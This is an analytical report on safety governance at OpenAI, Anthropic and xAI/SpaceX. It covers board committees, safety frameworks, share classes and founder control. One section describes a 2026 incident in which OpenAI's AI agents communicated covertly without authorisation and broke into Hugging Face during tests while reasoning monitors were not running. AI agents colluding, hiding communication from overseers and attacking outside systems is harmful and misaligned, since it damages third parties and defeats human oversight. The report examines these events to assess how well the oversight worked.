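### The two delays

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many others, he said, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

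Kolter was under oath and in a position to know, though he had a reason to present his own committee as effective. He did not identify the models or say what worried the committee, how long the delays lasted, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Without those details, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the delays were routine, such as a week's wait for a missing test result, or showed real independence, such as a three-month delay to a major product.

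The dates of the delays are also missing. Kolter had been chair since September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the October 2025 agreements. The delays therefore don't show that the attorneys general made the committee more effective.

The lack of pushback is encouraging if it means that managers accept the committee's authority. But it could also mean that the committee asked only for delays that had little effect on the company, or that managers already expected. Kolter spoke of requests rather than orders, so it is unknown whether managers would obey the committee if they strongly disagreed with it.

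Even so, the testimony supports the view that a board can more easily delay a product than remove a popular chief executive. Since Altman's dismissal in 2023, directors have held up models at least twice without any public revolt. Those models would probably have come out sooner without the committee, but the testimony doesn't show whether the delays made them safer.

### How OpenAI's two frameworks assign decisions

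Most safety decisions at OpenAI start with staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on severe risks, a decision to release a model has four steps:

1. Staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.
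3. If it has, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger ones.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.

The chief executive also appoints the group's members and its chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The SSC comes in after the chief executive's decision, with "visibility into processes" and the power to review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision. Under the framework, a release therefore goes ahead unless directors intervene. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that in practice the committee looks at models before release.

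In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Under SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the newer framework.

| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
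|---|---|---|
| Status | Company policy | Required by law |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Models covered | Includes some agents used only inside OpenAI | Mainly models released to outside users |
| Outside experts | OpenAI "will work with" them on some tests, if available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
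| Models at the Critical level | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No equivalent rule, according to Not For Private Gain |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. That is fair for outside testing and for stopping development, but the newer framework is broader in some ways, since it applies to much smaller disasters and adds harmful manipulation as a risk category. The larger problem is that OpenAI's strictest promises are in the document that SB 53 does not enforce.

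Neither framework is a good guide to the committee's present powers. The *Preparedness Framework* has mentioned the committee since its last update in April 2025, before the restructuring, but it gives the power to reverse a decision to "the Board", and OpenAI now has two boards. OpenAI promised to review the document at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not added the committee's power to halt a release. The *Frontier Governance Framework* came out after the restructuring, but its passage on accepting risk mentions only recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, not the committee.

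A manager who followed these passages could complete the process without learning that the committee can stop a release. The agreements with the attorneys general still apply despite the frameworks' omission. But staff are more likely to consult an internal procedure than a legal agreement, so the omission could affect which problems they report.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

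The following timeline of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents draws on Not For Private Gain's account and OpenAI's statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Staff notice unauthorised communication between agents but don't understand its significance |
| 27 June | Incident responders link suspicious activity to a test, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
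| 4 July | An internal server crashes because of the agents' activity, and OpenAI patches it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible, and says the SSC will oversee the investigation |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some internal work on Astra, a separate model |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause and says its largest planned run is on hold |
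| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |

The committee's first publicly known involvement was on 21 July, after the attack was over. Staff had at least three earlier occasions to consult it: when they noticed the communication in May, when they linked the activity to a test in June, and when they resumed testing in July. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. If nobody told the committee, it could not decide whether the tests should continue. If it did know, it either accepted the managers' judgment or failed to act. These would be different failures, and only the first would involve keeping a risk off the formal agenda.

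Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The June decision looks bad in hindsight, although responders may see plenty of odd behaviour that turns out to be harmless. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That may explain why this incident seemed routine, but it also suggests a pattern that a committee responsible for safety processes should have known about.

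Monitoring is the clearest example of a decision the committee could have influenced. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems for checking a model's written reasoning did not run on these tests. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated monitoring on training runs and internal use of its most advanced models, which it considered riskier. The committee could have prevented this gap without following every test, by requiring monitoring for all tests of models with strong hacking abilities.

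The incident also involved agents still in internal testing, a stage at which the committee is not known to have intervened. The delays Kolter described concerned models awaiting release, when managers need a decision that directors can hold up. The *Preparedness Framework* covers some internal systems, but most of its reports are due before a release. Directors who wait for those reports could miss a danger that arises months earlier.

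### The pause and the restart

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster work that let advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. It then stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and stressed that the model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model to reach that level.

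The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but had not done so when it gave Astra that rating. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". OpenAI could answer that the stricter controls it announced in August were the safeguards the rule called for, because the rule doesn't require them to appear in the framework. The company has since released Astra.

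The SSC exists to answer questions such as whether those controls were good enough. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its August announcements about the pauses, so the committee may have ordered the pauses, approved them or simply heard about them. Managers also had strong reasons to slow down after such a public failure. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept expensive delays, but they don't show that the committee caused them. It is also unclear what part the committee played in the restart on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI had said the run was on hold.

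### Whether part-time directors can oversee such decisions

Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that a committee of only part-time directors can oversee decisions like these without its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations.

The events of June and July support this criticism. Staff decided within days whether to continue a test, patch a server and start again. A committee that meets from time to time could not have followed all of this and would have depended on managers to tell it which problems were serious. The Safety Advisory Group could help, but the chief executive appoints its members. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a similar problem in 2023, when it relied on Altman for much of its information about the company.

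The committee can draw on a lot of expertise inside the company. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering Kolter's testimony, report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. But these people answer to managers, and their organisation has been changing. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026) that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

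The *OpenAI Report Card* states that the team was dissolved right before the Hugging Face incident, but on the *Financial Times*' dates the dissolution came afterwards, so it can't have caused the failure. The committee needs to know whether somebody still puts together a full account of a model's risks. If Jain does, the committee has one obvious person to ask, but if not, its part-time directors would have to piece that account together themselves.

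Safety staff may also have become more reluctant to speak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies, three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which the committee was supposed to oversee. All three deny acting outside the company's norms, and their letter gives only their side of the dispute. Balesni also wrote that he had discussed his work on monitoring with board members, so at least some researchers had direct contact with directors. Formal reports could not easily replace that contact if employees now feel that they could lose their jobs for talking to directors.

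The closest thing to a reply on the committee's capacity is *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, by the newest committee member, Christiano (2026). He wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance" and that the other members were taking the risks seriously. But he thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at about 15 per cent over three years. His appointment gives the committee more technical knowledge, but one more director can't do the work of a permanent staff.

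Outside researchers may help the committee more. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The committee will depend less on managers for evidence if these groups can report their findings to it directly.

The criticism is strongest for internal testing and weaker for releases. Part-time directors can hold up a release by asking for missing evidence, as Kolter says they have. They can't judge every alarm during a test, but they don't need to. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The committee could insist on rules like this, require a report whenever staff override one, and have a few staff of its own check that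 managers comply. The Foundation is already entitled to ask the PBC for such staff free of charge.

### The California and federal inquiries

Minutes or messages that emerge from Bonta's lawsuit against the Foundation and the PBC could show whether staff told the committee about the problems in May, June or early July. The lawsuit is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the state's claims.

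Members of Congress demanded urgent action after the incident, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the order as part of a wider investigation into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. The FTC can find that OpenAI broke the law without establishing that its directors failed in their duties, so the committee may play little part in the investigation.

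The House Oversight Committee's inquiry began in May, before the incident came to light, and the *Report Card* links it to concerns about Altman's business interests. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine those interests before OpenAI lists its shares. The inquiry and the request could matter indirectly to the SSC, because its members have to judge delays that would affect companies in which Altman has a stake.

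OpenAI has asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. Legally required audits would give the Safety and Security Committee evidence that managers could not withhold, provided the auditors had to report to the committee.

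## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder share

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no known power to stop the release of a model, but it elects a majority of the directors, who can stop one. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its founders gained 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Together, the trust and the founders now choose the whole board.

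### How Anthropic designed the trust

The documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which the company redesigned as a trust in 2023. Anthropic based its case for the trust on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't negotiate with an AI company, even though a dangerous model might harm them.

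Under company law, directors answer to shareholders, and companies often pay them in shares, so they have little incentive to protect the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that status alone doesn't make its directors answer to anyone who would object if they chose profit over the public benefit. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give most of its directors a second body to answer to.

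The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how it originally worked. The trust would elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three. Each step depended on time or on how much money Anthropic raised, but the trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. Investors in the 2023 and later funding rounds received a board seat of their own.

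Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic run the trust. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees have elected their own successors since. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees. The short terms let trustees replace a colleague who performs badly, but could also make it easy to drop a lone dissenter.

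The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information. Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions. On matters that don't require notice, the trustees have to know enough to ask the right question. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no publicly known agreement of this kind when it learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

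Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. The LTBT is instead a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal, here the same goal as Anthropic's. Morley and colleagues report that the company can enforce the trust in court, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but they mention no such right for the public. The people best placed to sue the trustees are therefore those whose financial interests the trustees are supposed to weigh against everyone else's. At OpenAI, two state attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's duties on the public's behalf.

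### Who filled the seats, and when

Under the 2021 plan, the committee would elect its first director in 2023. The first director the trust chose, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed a year later. The trust has since added Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

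Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave directors chosen by the trust a majority of the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston reviewed whether the trust had kept to its schedule and answered "Kinda". The majority came well before the final four-year deadline of September 2027. But fundraising milestones, which Anthropic left out of its 2023 announcement, could have entitled the trust to a majority much sooner. The trust may therefore have left seats empty that it was already entitled to fill.

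The trust's majority lasted a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, chosen by investors. Under the company's charter, the chief executive could normally break a tie.

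From May until at least early October, Dario Amodei and two allies could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors. During those months, Anthropic prepared its listing, including the new share for its founders. There is no evidence that the board split over the listing or anything else. But the trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling one seat. It did not do so for at least four months, and may not have done so before the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members". That phrase refers to seats, so the description remains accurate even if one is empty.

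The trustees have changed even more than the directors. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. Paul Christiano, the only one of the five who mainly worked on AI safety research, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Lichtenberg lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined after the original five and had also left.

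Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This is a fair description of its members, although the S-1 still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. In the trust's defence, its main job is to choose directors, and Bernanke and Fontaine have experience of crises in which officials had to act on incomplete evidence. But the directors it has chosen come from software, streaming, government and medicine. If neither the trustees nor their directors can evaluate a model's dangers themselves, they will depend on managers to explain those dangers, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did in 2023.

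### Choosing directors is the trust's main power

Descriptions of the trust sometimes overstate its direct power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important company decisions. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, however, the trust only receives notice of such decisions. Examples that loops found in the charter include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

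If the trustees wanted to stop a dangerous release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, because each director has a legal duty to use their own judgment rather than follow the trustees' instructions. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, and the new majority could order management to hold the model back. But replacing directors would take time, and managers might release the model first. The threat of removal is therefore more useful for influencing a company's general approach than for stopping a particular release.

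Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust chose both, so its appointees should be the first directors to hear about a serious safety problem. Whether the committee can halt a release depends on what the board has delegated to it, as it does at Alphabet.

The trustees can also criticise the company publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses progress towards the company's mission, ends with a commentary from the trust, and Daniela Amodei promises in the foreword to publish such a report every year. A trustee who used the commentary to describe a dispute with management would give outsiders evidence they otherwise lack, though publicity alone would not change a decision.

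### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models that it first published in 2023. Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, even if competitors carried on.

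The policy also set rules for changing it. In the version that applied before February, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board had to approve them in consultation with the trust. Proposed changes therefore went on a formal agenda, and the trustees could comment on them but not veto them. The rules don't show what the trustees advised.

The trust's directors could not have blocked the change alone, since they did not become a majority until April. For the few weeks after that, they had enough votes to restore the commitment, but Anthropic has not restored it. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The trust's directors may agree with management on this, in which case the trust isn't powerless here.

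A serious argument for dropping the commitment to pause is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful competitors may take the lead, and the developer loses the money and advanced models it needs for safety research. Critics can answer that a company most needs such a commitment when competition makes pausing expensive. A company that will pause only alongside its rivals gives the public little protection until they all agree.

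The procedure mattered because Anthropic had put the commitment in a company policy rather than in its charter. Amending the charter would ordinarily have required a shareholder vote. Anthropic could also have given the trust a veto over changes to the policy, like the one the OpenAI Foundation has over changes to its company's mission. Either arrangement would have made the commitment harder to drop, but also made mistakes in an experimental policy harder to correct.

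### The listing and the five classes of shares

Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June 2026 and published the S-1 on 26 October. It amended the filing a week later without changing the founders' or the trust's shares, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). KSL gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make Anthropic by far the largest test of whether a PBC can put its public purpose ahead of investors' demands.

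The company now has five classes of shares, and only Class A was on sale to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
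| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put 846.8 million of them, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. Under an unusual condition, employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

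The listing ended investors' right to elect one director through their preferred shares, so the trust and the founders can now together elect the whole board. Anthropic is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, and it has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations, a role that would normally require an independent director.

Large investors without votes can still apply financial pressure. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a pause that cut Anthropic's revenue could delay money it was counting on. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz puts its reserve at $131 billion, which should let it survive a delay of several months, but probably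 not a long one without new agreements with its suppliers.

### How the founders' share decides a vote

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic let outside experts test every new model before release, and 60 per cent of Class A votes favour it. If the founders oppose it and every share votes, the result is:

0.60 × 49.9 per cent = 29.9 per cent

The proposal fails, because even unanimous support from Class A shareholders would bring it to only 49.9 per cent. Low turnout among them lowers the official result further, since the founders always cast the full 50.1 per cent of total votes that their single share carries. If only four-fifths of Class A shares were voted, the same proposal would receive 26.6 per cent of the votes cast.

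If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A shareholders. The proposal then passes with 60 per cent:

(0.60 × 49.9 per cent) + (0.60 × 50.1 per cent) = 60 per cent

This will rarely happen while all seven founders take part, because seven yes-or-no votes can't tie. It becomes more likely if one founder abstains or leaves, because the other six could split evenly.

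Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that four of the seven founders are enough to control the vote. That number could fall to two, because the founders' share disappears only after their joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. If three were left, any two could decide how to cast 50.1 per cent of the votes.

The founders need very little stock to keep this power. At the time of the filing, each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares, which together made up roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and Lichtenberg reports that they could give away 98 per cent without losing their say over the controlling vote. Giving away 98 per cent would leave them with about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic, far less than the 6 per cent that Alphabet's founders hold while controlling that company. Dario Amodei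 can also vote the shares of two charities, which adds to the founders' influence within Class A.

The share also makes it hard to bring back a defeated proposal. With the founders opposed and full turnout, a proposal would need 30 per cent of Class A votes to reach the 15 per cent resubmission threshold, and just over half to reach the 25 per cent threshold. Even if Rule 14a-8 survives, its holding period prevents investors who bought shares at the listing from using it before November 2027.

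### Who can overrule or end the trust

In 2023 Anthropic provided three ways to make important changes to the trust:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

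Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe". The shareholder majority it required was to rise as the trust gained power, and reports before the listing put it at 85 per cent of votes.

The terms were hard to check because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years. In early October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders overrule the trust. The charter allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several share classes. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Critics had sought that agreement for years, and preparing to sell shares led Anthropic to publish it with the S-1, along with an agreement among its founders.

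The founders' share changes who can use any such failsafe. If the supermajority is counted across all general votes, investors can't reach it without the founders, because Class A shareholders hold 49.9 per cent of those votes. At the old threshold of 85 per cent, the founders would need the support of about 70 per cent of Class A votes.

Mowshowitz instead concludes from the S-1 that employees have the decisive role, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the creation of Class E, which gives employees votes on limited matters but no money. The trust's remaining protection depends largely on how many employees would have to agree and how freely they could vote against the people who run the company.

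This arrangement looks a lot like the alliance of chief executive and employees that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 without any legal power to do so. At Anthropic, a similar alliance could apparently overrule the trust by a vote. The trust does have one advantage over OpenAI's board, because OpenAI's employees could threaten to move together to Microsoft, whereas Anthropic's would lose their Class E votes if they joined a competitor.

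Anthropic has also planned for the founders' share and the trust's share to disappear. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any outside investor's takeover of the board. If the trust's share goes too, directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This flexibility could help the company fix a trust that worked badly, but it also means the trust is not a permanent part of the structure.

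### Founder control as protection for the mission

Anthropic argues that without its founders' votes, investors would push it to put profit first. It describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Alphabet and Meta make similar claims about long-term thinking, but the argument is stronger for Anthropic's founders in one respect, because they have promised to give away most of their wealth and so would personally lose less from an expensive safety measure than most founders would.

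An example from Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) suggests what such protection might achieve. He imagines that Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run the company. Musk's 2022 offer was so high that their duties to shareholders would still have required them to accept it. A PBC's directors could take the public interest into account. At Anthropic, the founders could also vote against a sale, so a buyer would have to persuade them as well as pay the shareholders.

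But the founders' votes protect their own judgment, which may not favor safety. If they decided that Anthropic had to release a risky model to keep up with its rivals, investors who wanted more caution could not outvote them. The trust's directors could still refuse, since they hold a majority of seats when all are filled. The combination works best if the founders shield the company from investors while the trust restrains the founders, and it works badly if the founders can also remove that restraint.

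Zach Stein-Perlman raised a related worry before the listing in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. Shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and the details were secret. His conclusion was tentative because he was arguing from what Anthropic had not published.

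The listing partly addresses Stein-Perlman's worry about shareholders in general. The trust agreement is public, investors can't easily abolish the trust by themselves, and Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. But the listing also moves the threat closer to management. If Mowshowitz is right, the threat to the trust now comes mainly from the founders, two of whom are the company's most senior executives, and the people who work for them.

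Other critics focus on how loosely the mission is defined. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, likewise argues that the mission "needs machinery". A trustee who thinks the company has gone wrong therefore has no agreed measure to cite and has to persuade colleagues that the trustee's judgment is better than management's.

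### The Ben & Jerry's argument for an investor override

Fried and Reiter have nearly the opposite concern to Stein-Perlman's. They worry that guardians with power over a company but no money in it will harm both its investors and its mission, a danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk." An AI company's guardians could do far more damage than Ben & Jerry's independent board did in its dispute with Unilever, because they could shut down products the whole business depends on.

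According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the arrangement, though they don't think this solves the conflict between mission and profit. Ordinary disagreement would not be enough to produce a supermajority, so the trustees could still make unpopular decisions. If the trustees did something most investors considered disastrous, investors could lawfully stop them without needing to withhold money or encourage staff to leave.

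An override of this kind is least helpful when safety is most expensive. Suppose the trust's directors halted Anthropic's best model for a year because they thought it might escape human control. Investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of them might agree to remove the trust for that reason alone. They would lose the same amount whether the halt was wise or reckless, so an override meant to protect them from a bad trust could also be used to remove a good one.

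Fried and Reiter can reply that a trust with no override might not survive such a crisis anyway. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority in 2023 and still gave way within days. If investors and staff will find a way to resist a decision they consider disastrous, a high voting threshold at least makes them gather broad support first. It also gives the trustees time to explain their decision, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

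The listing weakens this defence of Anthropic. Fried and Reiter praised an override that belonged to investors, but investors now cannot form a majority of the general vote without the founders. If the founders and employees hold the override, it mainly protects the people who run the company. Investors might still benefit, since those people may own stock and care about its price. But Fried and Reiter complained that self-appointed guardians are accountable to nobody, and that complaint applies at least as well to seven founders with 50.1 per cent of the votes as to five trustees.

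### Evidence that the trust has changed a decision

In the three years since the trust was created, its best-documented acts have been appointments. It has elected directors and replaced most of its own members, and it has also contributed to an annual report. None of this shows that it stopped a model or forced Anthropic to adopt a safety measure that managers opposed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a slightly better record, because its chair testified under oath that it had requested two delays.

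Statements by departing trustees are weak evidence that the trust influences Anthropic. When Zachary Robinson left, Anthropic published an announcement in which he praised the commitment of its leaders and trustees to safety. His view carries some weight because he had access to information that outsiders lack. But praise for the company's leaders isn't evidence that the trust changed anything they did, and Anthropic might not have published a statement from a trustee who left in anger.

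Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model is the sort of caution the trust was meant to encourage. But executives had their own reasons to restrict a model with dangerous abilities, including the risk of lawsuits, new laws and damage to the company's reputation. Trustees' advice would count as influence only if the release would have been wider without it. Board minutes or testimony from someone involved could settle that, as Kolter's testimony partly did for OpenAI.

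The trust may also work by making confrontation unnecessary. Executives who know that it elects most of the board may drop a risky plan before anyone objects. Anthropic originally aimed to give directors better incentives, not to have trustees intervene in ordinary business. But the public record would look much the same whether the trust had this kind of influence or none.

A better test may come soon, because Anthropic warned in its November amendment that it "may imminently" reach the point, defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, at which AI is dramatically speeding up its own progress. Rijo reports that reaching this point would trigger extra safety rules. According to Mowshowitz, the company's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. If the trust's directors thought the safeguards were inadequate, they would have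 to vote against the founders on the central part of that plan.

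## xAI and SpaceX: ending public benefit status and going public

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, but it gave up that status in May 2024. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which listed its shares in June 2026. Musk holds about 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes, and its bylaws make it unusually hard for other shareholders to call a vote or sue the directors.

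### How xAI gave up its benefit status

As a benefit corporation, xAI had to pursue "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law also required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

xAI ended the status by filing with Nevada's secretary of state, during Musk's legal dispute with OpenAI over its nonprofit mission, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Hardly anyone noticed. A year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that were public benefit corporations, and Musk's own lawyer described it as one in a filing against OpenAI. The change became public later in 2025, when CNBC reported on records found by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and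 Technology, an advocacy group, according to a summary on Dailymotion.

OpenAI could not have made such a change unnoticed, because two attorneys general supervise the charity that controls it, whereas no charity controlled xAI.

### How much the public lost

The group that found the records accused xAI of using its public benefit status for publicity and then abandoning it. xAI never published an impact report, which partly supports the accusation. But it held the status for less than a year and a half, so it may have been required to publish only one.

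It is unclear who could have forced xAI to comply. US benefit corporation laws usually let shareholders and directors sue over the public purpose, but not members of the public. If Nevada's law worked the same way, a person harmed by xAI's chatbot, Grok, could not have relied on the company's benefit status in court. An investor might have been able to, but would have had little financial reason to make the company less profitable. Critics of Nevada law also argue that it shields companies from their shareholders.

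The practical loss was therefore probably small. xAI's directors lost a legal duty to consider the public, and outsiders lost the prospect of a yearly report. Neither the duty nor the report would have let anyone outside the company stop a model, a power the OpenAI Foundation has.

### Musk's control of SpaceX

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. SpaceX had already moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Under SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, its charter, it can pursue any lawful business for profit, with no public benefit purpose.

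SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B*. That price valued the company at roughly $1.8 trillion. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. According to SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold about 92 per cent of the Class B shares and 82.4 per cent of all votes after the sale, or 82.3 per cent of all votes if the underwriters used their full option to buy more shares.

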